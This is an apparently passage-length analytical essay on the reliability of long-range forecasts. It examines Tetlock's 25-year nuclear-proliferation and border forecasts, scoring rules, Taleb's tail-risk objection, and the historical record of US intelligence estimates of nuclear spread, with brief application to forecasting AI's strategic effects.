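Vague thresholds are the most familiar fault. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast from that year expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against a measurement.

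A question with a precise threshold can still measure the wrong thing, or start to over time. The US–China incident question counts only military casualties. As both sides replace crewed aircraft with drones, they could shoot at each other more often while the answer stays "no". The study tracked China's share of high-impact AI papers partly because some Chinese universities work closely with the armed forces. But if those universities began keeping their best military work secret, the share could fall even as China's military AI improved. The nuclear command question counts a network that cleans up signals the same as one that selects targets. The forecasters considered signal cleaning one of the likelier uses, so a "yes" might reveal little about how soon or how reliably a state could launch.

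Records may not settle a question even when nobody is hiding them. Open Philanthropy describes a forecast about the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The two sources researchers used to check it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A question that runs to 2039 should name a second source in case the first disappears. Sometimes the facts themselves stay disputed. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley in 2020, but the forecasters in the 2022 study could not agree whether it would have met their criteria, because public reports did not establish exactly where it took place or whether China had crossed the line of control. This disagreement affected the base rate they started from.

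Simple mistakes also ruin questions. Williams and colleagues had to discard one about democracy scores because a typing error gave the required change as 0.3 in one place and 0.03 in another. China scored 0.04 in 2022 on that scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.3 would make it slightly more democratic than India, while a rise of 0.03 would leave it among the least democratic countries in the study. Their appendix also has two versions of a question about warheads, one with a threshold of 13,000 in military stockpiles and the other with 15,000 in total.

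The choice of questions can favour one side even if each question is well written. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies was "dove"-ish, meaning that it tended to favour reducing nuclear forces. Some experts think stronger arsenals make war less likely by improving deterrence. The median expert thought that six of the listed policies together would halve the risk of catastrophe. Participants were not given a hawkish set, so the survey does not show whether they would have expected one to reduce the risk as much.

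A set of questions about AI could be lopsided in the same way if it covered submarine tracking, cyber attacks and automated launches but not decoys, better network defences or new ways to hide missiles. Williams and colleagues chose events for their first survey by interviewing 14 nuclear specialists about what would raise or lower their estimates, and by looking for points on which experts were likely to disagree. The organisers of an AI survey could ask people who expect slow diffusion to write half the questions and people who expect a decisive advantage to write the other half, before either group sees a forecast.

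## What a 25-year test of expert forecasts found

In 2015 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner wrote, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, that they saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and a few lucky hits. Forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 partly contradict this. Specialists on nuclear weapons were better than other educated people at telling 25 years ahead which countries were likely to acquire them, but specialists on borders had no such advantage.

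### The forecasters and their questions

The forecasts came from Expert Political Judgment, a project that Tetlock ran for almost 20 years. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), 284 specialists made about 29,000 predictions for it. In a typical question, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields or a simple extrapolation of past frequencies. Some commentators concluded that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, but Tetlock and colleagues say the data never showed this.

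Accuracy fell as the forecast period grew longer. But when Tetlock published the main results in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due. Few people expected to find any skill that far ahead, so he had asked the longest questions only occasionally, as a side exercise.

Thirteen people took part in that exercise in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders. A border change counted if a breakaway region won recognition from at least one other state, or if force or negotiation moved a boundary between states. Borders changed within 25 years in nine of the 40 cases, including Sudan, Kosovo and Russia's border with Ukraine.

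The study classified forecasters as nuclear specialists based on their own answers. In 1988, four of the 13 agreed that they had spent a good portion of their careers on nuclear weapons. In 1997, 11 of the 34 rated their nuclear expertise 4 or 5 out of 5, which the instructions reserved for people who had written on the subject. Nine gave themselves a 4 or 5 on borders. The others were well-educated generalists, so the study compared specialists with informed outsiders, not the general public.

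Everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so anyone who thought a probability was below 5% had to round it to zero. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or roughly a minute per probability.

### What the specialists got right

The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better.

| Forecaster or baseline | Spread of nuclear weapons | Border changes |
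|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Base rate for every question | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons was larger at ten years than at five. At five years they scored 0.02, the same as both baselines, and the others scored 0.03. At ten years the specialists scored 0.03, the others 0.06 and the base rate 0.09. Only one of the 42 questions had ended in a change after five years, so a forecast of no change was almost unbeatable at that point. The larger advantage at ten years therefore does not mean that the distant future was easier to predict.

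Specialists had given an average probability of 0.72 to the nuclear events that happened within 25 years, and the others had given 0.52. For the events that didn't happen, the averages were 0.09 and 0.13. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gave the averages for individual countries, combining both years.

| Country | Specialists | Others | Declared nuclear power by 2022? |
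|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.75 | 0.54 | Yes |
| North Korea | 0.72 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Pakistan | 0.71 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Iran | 0.52 | 0.46 | No |
| Iraq | 0.37 | 0.49 | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.06 | 0.14 | No |
| Japan | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| South Korea | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Taiwan | 0.01 | 0.07 | No |

Both groups put the right three countries at the top. The specialists placed Pakistan 19 percentage points above Iran, the next country on their list. The other group placed Pakistan only two points above Iraq, a gap too small to guide a government deciding where to send its inspectors.

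One forecaster said in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that strong pressures held most of them back. The forecaster did, however, expect India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and North Korea to follow in five to ten years. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Judging by their numbers, most of the specialists reasoned in much the same way.

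The specialists' main strength was recognising the countries that would build weapons. In forecasts about events that did happen, specialists gave a probability above 50% in 68% of cases, compared with 29% for the others. False alarms were about equally rare in both groups, at 1.9% of specialists' forecasts about events that never happened and 2.1% of the others'. The published false-positive rates can make specialists seem more cautious because they count false alarms as a share of each group's forecasts above 50%. Across all three time horizons, those rates were 23% for specialists (15 of 66) and 45% for the others (37 of 83).

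Specialists and other forecasters performed almost equally well on border changes. For changes that happened within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 0.37 and the others 0.41. Both groups had given an average of 0.14 to changes that did not happen. Forecasters tended to overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimate border changes. With each extra year, their errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

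### Combining and extending forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, most of all at 25 years. Part of this gain is guaranteed by arithmetic. For any question,

Brier score of the average forecast = average of the individual Brier scores − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09, which is better. An average forecast can never score worse than the average of its members' scores. The study's average forecasts also beat most of the individuals, and the base rate, on both subjects and at every time horizon, which is more informative because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

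Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, which estimates how much the forecasters' information differs and adjusts the combined forecast accordingly. With enough forecasters, it did best at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average was slightly better at 25. The elaborate method also had the advantage of starting from the true base rates, which nobody could have known in 1997. Someone combining 25-year forecasts today therefore loses little by using a simple average.

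The researchers then checked whether people extended their forecasts to longer periods logically. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over 5 years should become 36% over 10 and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who began at 10% or more raised their later figures too little, as if anchored to their first one. Nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures. Forecasters can avoid this error by calculating the later figures, then adjusting them if they have reason to expect the risk to change.

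### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

Three political scientists wrote commentaries on the results. Daniel Treisman, in *What is predictable?*, proposed that expertise helps when the causes of an event are moderately regular. If they are very regular, anyone can predict the outcome, and if they are very irregular, no one can. A country that wants nuclear weapons has to go through a fairly fixed set of technical steps, whereas borders change for many different local reasons, and few people are experts on secession in all of Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Canada.

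Treisman's idea fits the results, but he proposed it after seeing them. To use it for forecasting, someone would have to first rate how regular several subjects are and then see where the specialists did better.

Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggested that newspaper readers can follow a border dispute but miss the technical obstacles to building a bomb, and so expect too many new nuclear powers. Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, blamed a then-popular theory that states without a reliable protector will eventually get nuclear weapons. If the generalists believed it, they would likely have overestimated the chance that states with dangerous neighbours and enough money and skill would build a bomb.

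The country averages only partly support this. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists to six of the eight states the theory identifies, all except Germany and Iran. But they also gave higher probabilities to the 12 other candidates that stayed non-nuclear, averaging 0.08 compared with the specialists' 0.04, so they may just have been less willing to give very low numbers. Neither explanation accounts for the generalists' uncertainty about India, Pakistan and North Korea, which was the larger difference between the groups.

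Poast also questioned whether yes-or-no forecasts are worth scoring, because a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO instead expanded, and the large western powers stayed at peace with one another. The forecast is closer to untested than accurate, since nobody knows what would have happened without NATO, though Poast counts it as accurate. He is right, however, that a government learns more from knowing what would raise or lower a risk than from an estimate of the risk alone.

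### How much three events can prove

The five nuclear changes that forecasters had to predict come from only three events, because questions about Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both survey years. The three events were not independent, since Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year.

Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the countries that went nuclear, with false alarms on only 4% of the rest. But the 82% comes from forecasts about one country. Pakistan was the only country that went nuclear within five years of either survey, and nine of the 11 specialists who made forecasts about it put the chance at 30% or more.

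The main test of the specialists' advantage has a similar problem. It treats 126 combinations of question and time horizon as independent evidence, although each country appears three times in each survey and most appear in both. The test puts the probability that the advantage arose by chance at less than one in a thousand. The true probability must be higher because of the overlap, but nobody has worked out how much higher.

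About 65% of all the answers were zero. Some of these zeros meant "impossible" and others meant "perhaps 4%", a difference that matters when forecasting rare disasters. For future studies, Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking whether an event will ever happen and, if so, by what date it becomes 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened.

The base-rate baseline had the benefit of hindsight, but it was a weak comparison because it gave Sweden the same probability as Pakistan, which even a casual newspaper reader could have improved on. A short checklist would be a better comparison. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or economic help could make it stop. They did not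 test the checklist, so the specialists may have forecast no better than it would have.

The choice of subjects also favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues looked for uncommon changes, ones that occurred in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. They admit that this gave forecasters a reasonable chance and that the period was calm. The specialists kept their lead even when only the three countries that went nuclear counted, and also when Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya were added. This is a good answer to the possible objection that most of the candidate countries, such as Sweden and Brazil, were easy to dismiss.

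Luck is harder to rule out as an explanation for the specialists' lead. Iran might well have built a bomb before 2022, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if it had. The lead grew slightly, because the specialists had given Iran a higher probability than the others had. When the researchers assumed that an arms race had also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, everyone's scores became much worse and the lead shrank but did not disappear.

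Tetlock and colleagues call the two sides of this debate radical sceptics and moderate meliorists. Sceptics think specialists who forecast well 25 years ahead were lucky that history suited their assumptions. Meliorists think that some things are predictable and that forecasters can get better at predicting them. Either side can explain away almost any result, so Tetlock and colleagues want opponents to design studies together and state beforehand how far each result would change their minds. A group including Tetlock (2025) has since tried such an "adversarial collaboration" on the risks of AI.

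Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bet on the size of the specialists' advantage over generalists, measured in standard deviations. A sceptic might expect an advantage of 0, give or take 0.1, and a meliorist 0.2, give or take 0.15. On nuclear weapons, the advantage was 0.4. If both bets are normal distributions, that result is about 800 times more likely under the meliorist's bet than the sceptic's. On borders, the generalists were ahead by 0.08, which is about six times more likely under the sceptic's bet. These ratios are too extreme to take literally, because the bets leave out sampling error and Tetlock and colleagues wrote both after seeing the data. Such bets would be much more informative if each side wrote its own before the next study.

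### The nuclear war that did not happen

In 1997 the 34 forecasters also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, specialists gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon in combat, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what the scores would have been if someone had.

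| Outcome | Brier score: specialists | Brier score: others | Logarithmic score: specialists | Logarithmic score: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

A lower score is better on both measures, so one war would have reversed the ranking. Whoever gives a disaster the lowest probability scores best as long as it doesn't happen, regardless of how well they understand nuclear deterrence. Forecasters who thought deterrence was robust therefore scored better than those who thought it fragile, but this isn't evidence that it was robust.

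Specialists and generalists nearly agreed on the chance of nuclear use within a century, at 40% and 42%. The specialists' figures are consistent, since 5% per decade compounds to 40% over ten decades. The generalists' ten-year figure of 13% would compound to 75%. This comparison can mislead, because when people each expect a different constant risk, their average forecast grows more slowly than compounding the average ten-year figure implies. Still, it is hard to see why a forecaster should trust both the generalists' ten-year figure and their hundred-year figure.

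Tetlock and colleagues prefer logarithmic scoring to Brier scoring for disasters, and the two methods differ most for very small probabilities. If a war happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in 100 and one who gave it one chance in 10,000 get almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.9998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

The choice of scoring rule also affects which group has the better expected score. Ignoring the possibility of a war after 2007, the specialists had the better expected Brier score unless the true chance of war in the first decade was above about 29%. Under logarithmic scoring, the threshold is about 17%.

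Logarithmic scoring requires finer probabilities than the 1997 forecasters could give. The penalty is infinite when an event rated 0 happens, so Tetlock and colleagues changed every 0 to 0.01. This made the penalty for each such miss 4.6, but it would have been 6.9 if they had chosen 0.001. The study's logarithmic scores therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

### Whether probability is the right thing to forecast

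The former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb raises a more basic objection, that yes-or-no forecasts miss what matters about disasters. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that a few extreme cases account for most of the harm from pandemics and wars. In such "fat-tailed" distributions, an average of past cases is of little use for predicting the future, because the next case may be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

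Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the objection in a formula. Let K be a threshold, such as a million deaths, and let P(x) be the probability that a war kills more than x people. The expected number of deaths from wars above the threshold is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

A yes-or-no forecast gives only P(K), but the integral depends on how quickly the probability falls as wars get larger. Suppose it falls in proportion to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. For any α above 1, the whole expression equals K × P(K) × α/(α − 1). With a 10% chance of a war that kills more than a million, the expected toll is 150,000 if α is 3 and 1.1 million if α is 1.1. A forecaster who said 10% would get the same Brier score in both cases. Taleb and colleagues believe that α for wars is below 1. If so, the expected toll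 is infinite in this model, and in reality it depends almost entirely on the largest war that could occur.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure such tail risks. The US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would be settled soon and had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a "yes". Better forecasts also reduce false alarms. In their illustration, a government that wants to catch half of all real threats has to accept false alarms on 31% of harmless cases if it relies on ordinary forecasters, but only 16% with superforecasters.

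They also argue that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. Taleb and colleagues want proof of safety before anyone takes a risk that could spread through a whole system, but they accept that some alarms are frivolous. Someone has to identify those by judging how likely the feared harm is. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could have stopped the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

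Each side has a point the other has not answered. Taleb and colleagues ask whether revising the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference, and it probably would not. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. That change might have mattered a great deal. Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting methods probably help less as events get rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping.

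A forecaster can partly answer Taleb's objection by asking about several thresholds. Asking the blackout question for 3, 14 and 30 days gives three points on the curve P(x), but does not provide an estimate for a six-month blackout. A forecaster would need a theory of how such damage spreads and how fast engineers can repair it to make that estimate.

### Whether AI's strategic role changes slowly

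The specialists succeeded on a question with several features that made it easier to forecast. Nuclear weapons had existed for more than 40 years, so the technical steps were known, and so were the reasons why some states had stopped pursuing them. The forecasters also had a list of candidates and had to judge which would acquire nuclear weapons next.

Claim (b), that AI alters existing strategic weapons, comes closest to this. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, they rebuild their forces slowly, and their reasons for relying on submarines or mobile missiles are well understood. A specialist on nuclear forces might well predict better than a generalist which state would change its forces first. That prediction would still depend heavily on whether AI can track submarines at all, and knowledge of past arsenals isn't enough to determine that.

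Claim (c), about national power in general, also partly concerns slow-moving trends. Tetlock and colleagues list countries' rankings by economic output among the things that change slowly enough to forecast, though they did not test this. But people who expect AI research to be automated think the rankings could shift within a few years. Citing the 25-year results as a reason for confidence about this claim therefore assumes that the rankings will keep changing slowly.

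Claim (a), that an AI system itself produces strategic effects, is more like the nuclear war question. Nothing that clearly meets the definition has happened yet, so the base rate is zero, and the experts who dismiss the danger most firmly will have the best scores until such an event happens. The claim is also about whether a new kind of weapon will exist, so forecasting it is closer to asking physicists in 1938 about the atomic bomb than to asking about Pakistan in 1997. The 25-year study contains no question of that kind.

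If such a weapon did appear, the question of which states would get it next would be much more like the one the specialists answered well. A forecaster can therefore estimate the probability that the weapon will exist separately from the probability that a particular state will acquire it if it does. The 1988 and 1997 results give some reason to trust specialists on the second probability if the weapon takes visible effort to build, but little reason if a state can acquire it by copying a file.

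## How forecasts about nuclear weapons turned out

The specialists Tetlock surveyed were good at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Governments have been making similar forecasts since 1945, with far more at stake, and have often done worse. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveys six decades of forecasts by US intelligence agencies and independent experts. Most were too pessimistic, and the independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies. Declassified estimates and later histories support much of this, but some of the estimates were badly wrong in the opposite direction.

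### When a country would test its first bomb

In October 1946, American analysts thought the Soviet Union could probably produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that they then studied the question for almost three years and moved towards the later date. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 most probable and mid-1950 the earliest possible date. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Some analysts still hadn't heard about the test weeks later and gave mid-1953 again three days before President Truman announced it, according to *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr).

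*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a 1948 estimate reproduced by Atomic Archive, called it only "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb by mid-1950. The analysts would therefore have given almost no chance to a bomb by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first, and the logarithmic score penalises that kind of error severely.

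The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. They knew it lacked high-grade ore, and they estimated its reserves from pre-war geological surveys. From December 1946, an engineer in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld was making very pure calcium, which the Soviets could use to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon sending them 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The entire United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. The analysts concluded that the Soviets lacked the ore for such a large programme and that it must be going badly, but the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had spies inside that project and already knew that a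 bomb would work.

The table shows how US agencies' nuclear forecasts for three countries turned out. It follows Yusuf except for the Soviet forecasts, which are taken from the declassified estimates because those give fuller dates.

| Country and year of first test | Forecast made in | Expected first test | How the forecast did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (1949) | 1946 | 1950–1953 | One to four years too late |
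| Soviet Union (1949) | 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | About four years too late |
| China (1964) | 1957 | After 1967 | At least three years too late |
| China (1964) | 1960 | 1962–1964 | Right |
| China (1964) | 1963 | 1963–1964 | Right |
| India (1974) | 1963 | 1967–1968 | Six or seven years too early |
| India (1974) | 1966 | 1967 | Seven years too early |

Yusuf writes that the agencies completely missed China's progress. That seems harsh, since two of these three forecasts were right, but the agencies did change their minds in between. In 1962 they thought the Chinese test might come several years after 1963 because Soviet aid had slowed.

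The 1966 forecast for India is harder to score. Yusuf's table lists it as seven years too early, but elsewhere he calls the same estimate correct because the analysts had singled out India as able to build a bomb "over the next several years". India's first nuclear test came eight years after the forecast, which is longer than "several" usually means. Yusuf also says that nobody predicted India's decision to declare itself a nuclear power in 1998. One of Tetlock's forecasters had expected India to do so soon, but the forecasters' answers were still unpublished when Yusuf wrote.

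### How many weapons there would be

After 1949, American analysts mostly overestimated Soviet forces. Between 1955 and 1957 they projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. Garthoff gives these figures in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

The forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles were much less accurate, although until March 1957 analysts expected the first ones to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested one that August and launched Sputnik in October. In Garthoff's view, the analysts had panicked by December. They allowed for up to 500 missiles by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had four. Four is consistent with "up to 500", so a forecaster should also give a lower limit and a most likely figure.

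The US military services disagreed about the size of the Soviet missile force. Army and Navy intelligence gave lower figures, which were closer to the truth. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and land-based missiles, gave the highest. In June 1961, it said the Soviets might have 1,450 missiles by mid-1966. Satellite photographs later in 1961 showed that they had deployed only a handful.

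Analysts then made the opposite mistake. According to an internal CIA review from April 1989, they cut their projections after seeing the photographs and so failed to anticipate a massive Soviet build-up in the second half of the 1960s. Yusuf misses this error because he says the Soviet force stayed at 209 launchers until the end of the decade. Garthoff, whom he cites, says it stayed at that level only from 1963 to 1965 and reached 1,450 in 1971.

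The next set of forecasters used the build-up as a guide to how fast the Soviets would deploy new weapons, and so overestimated the pace. In 1975 they projected that new models would make up 93% of Soviet intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers by 1985. The actual share was 56%. At that pace the Soviets would have reached 93% in about 1991, six years later than projected. The CIA found the same bias in every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986. Of 17 weapon systems, analysts expected ten too early, six at about the right time and one too late. The reviewers blamed technical problems in Soviet programmes, arms control limits that slowed some of them, and analysts' poor understanding of what the Soviet armed forces wanted.

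Some forecasts were accurate. After the superpowers agreed to limit missile launchers and bombers, analysts predicted the numbers of both well throughout the 1970s. Their ranges for the total number of Soviet warheads from 1970 to 1977 also contained the true figure, but in the middle of the decade this was partly luck. They expected modernisation to go faster than it did, but they also assumed each submarine missile carried about half as many warheads as it did, so the two errors cancelled out.

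The reviewers recommended comparing each new projection with all those from the previous ten years, because small annual corrections can hide a lasting bias. Even this would not have helped analysts foresee the largest change. In late 1988 CIA analysts still expected the Soviets to extensively modernise all their intercontinental forces by the late 1990s.

### How many countries would have them

The best-known forecast of nuclear spread came from President Kennedy on 21 March 1963, when he was worried about slow negotiations with the Soviet Union over a ban on nuclear tests. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him as "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful", there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of four". *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) continues the quotation with "by 1975 fifteen or twenty". It also quotes a later answer, in which he described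 a 1970s world where "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the weapons.

People who repeat Kennedy's warning often change it. Gard leaves out "unless we are successful". Kennedy's figures were totals, but Yusuf writes of 15 to 25 new nuclear states, and Squassoni (2021), in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes of up to 25 new ones.

By 1970 there were five nuclear powers, or six with Israel, which has never declared its weapons. India tested a device in 1974. Today there are nine, still fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970. Extending the past trend would have given a more accurate forecast at first. In the 18 years before he spoke, three countries had followed the United States in acquiring nuclear weapons, or one every six years. At that rate, there would have been six nuclear powers in 1975, and there were six or seven, depending on whether India counts. But the same rate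 gives 14 or 15 for 2026, far more than the actual nine.

A month before the news conference, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a more careful forecast. He listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four eventually did, though South Africa later dismantled its arsenal.

Others expected nuclear weapons to spread much further. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries with the potential and incentive to build nuclear explosives, but only Pakistan and South Africa did so. Yusuf calculates that there would now be at least 19 nuclear powers if every country that was ever a leading suspect had built the bomb.

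Every country that built the bomb had been on at least one forecaster's list of suspects beforehand. This is weak evidence of skill, because enough long lists will together include almost every candidate. North Korea was on neither McNamara's list nor the CIA's. Tetlock's specialists did something harder, because they also gave low probabilities to most of the countries that stayed non-nuclear.

### Why so many forecasts were wrong

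Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters confused the ability to build a bomb with the wish to have one. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey claimed that every country able to make atomic weapons had done so. But Canada did not want them, although Beaton and his co-author John Maddox judged that it had been able to make them since 1957.

The same confusion spoiled the only forecasts Yusuf found with an explicit method. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technology and industry to identify 12 countries that could make a few bombs within five years. Of these, only France, China and India ever built any. The explicit method did not help predict which countries would build bombs because it measured only their technical and industrial capacity. Predicting which states will build AI weapons by counting their advanced chips would risk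 the same mistake.

McNamara rated China's motivation to build nuclear weapons as high, Israel's and Egypt's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and the other countries' as low or unclear. China and Israel were the only countries on his list to build the bomb within the decade. Kennedy left these distinctions out of his public warning, so every capable country sounded equally dangerous.

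Alarming events also changed the forecasts. Beaton had been fairly optimistic in 1962, before China's first test. In 1966 American intelligence thought only India was likely to build a bomb over the next several years, but in 1975, a year after India's first test, the CIA had its list of ten countries. Yusuf finds a third surge of pessimism after 2003, when the world learned that a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology. A new nuclear power is a reason to raise the estimated risk for its rivals, but a much weaker reason to raise it for Spain, which was also on the 1975 list.

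Analysts had little incentive to avoid overestimating the Soviet threat. Garthoff explains that they thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would merely mean spending too much on defence. This reasoning may be sensible for planning a defence budget, but it produces badly calibrated forecasts.

Forecasters also underestimated security guarantees, in which a great power promises to defend an ally. In 1960 American intelligence said that European countries would probably do without their own bombs as long as they trusted the United States to protect them. But in the 1970s many experts thought that allies were about to lose this trust, especially in East Asia. Some considered Japan certain to build a bomb unless Washington renewed its commitment, and others predicted that Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would build bombs in turn, each prompting the next. None of the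 three has built one, even though North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. These failed forecasts fit Solingen's criticism of the theory that states without a reliable protector will build the bomb.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, blames a deeper assumption, that nuclear weapons spread naturally. In 1961 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter began calling their spread "proliferation," a word biologists use for cells multiplying by division, which involves no decision. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor led experts to make this assumption and to debate only how fast the bomb would spread or whether its spread was dangerous. Even Solingen, a critic of this way of thinking, has occasionally feared a chain reaction in Southeast Asia.

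Experts who expect nuclear weapons to spread will remember the countries that built a bomb unexpectedly and forget the ones they wrongly expected to build one. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work. After American forces found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, some experts suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria.

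Healey and the National Planning Association made their gloomy forecasts before Wohlstetter used the word, so it can't be the original cause. But Yusuf's survey supports the broader criticism. He found no forecast that questioned whether nuclear weapons would keep spreading, and even the optimists hoped only to slow the spread.

### Telling a bad forecast from a useful warning

Kennedy wanted his forecast to be wrong. Governments agreed on a partial test ban later in 1963 and on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. By the end of 1970, 57 states had joined the 1968 treaty, and 191 belong to it now. Most observers agree that it played the pivotal role in halting the spread, according to the introduction to Squassoni's collection. Yusuf thinks intelligence warnings in the late 1950s may have encouraged Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, to pursue arms control. If so, it would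 be unfair to judge Kennedy's forecast harshly because there are only nine nuclear powers.

This defence needs evidence, and dates are the easiest kind to check. Kennedy feared ten nuclear powers by 1970, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only that year, so the treaty can explain little of the shortfall by then, though it could explain more by 1975.

Government archives could also help show whether the warnings worked. If they did, some of the suspected countries should have started towards a bomb and then stopped because of a treaty, a guarantee or a threat. Yusuf says that most of the suspects never began a weapons programme, including all the European countries that stayed non-nuclear, which suggests the warnings were false alarms. That may be too sweeping, since *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) counts Italy among the countries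 that used nuclear efforts partly to bargain for security commitments or other advantages. An early enough guarantee might also have kept a country from ever starting, in which case the archives would contain no record of an abandoned programme.

Another check is to compare treaty members with countries that refused to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built the bomb. This pattern is consistent with the treaty restraining its members, but it would also be expected if the treaty did nothing, because governments that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out.

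The missile forecasts are a better test of whether forecasters tended to exaggerate. American agencies made them in secret, and they could hardly have frightened the Soviet Union into building fewer missiles. Garthoff worries that they had the opposite effect, because the United States armed itself against the expected threat and the Soviet Union could then respond. For example, a 1950 forecast of 200 Soviet atomic bombs by mid-1954, which proved much too high, helped persuade Truman to expand American forces. Arms control explains part of the slow modernisation after 1975, but not the gap between the forecast of 500 missiles and the actual four. The same agencies also forecast nuclear spread, so it is reasonable to suspect that they exaggerated there too.

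Kennedy's figure for 1970 therefore looks like a bad forecast. His figures for later in the decade are harder to judge because he didn't define "successful" or give separate numbers for success and failure. McNamara's memorandum came closer to doing this, since it covered how nuclear weapons might spread both with and without a test ban.

### Forecasts of renewed spread

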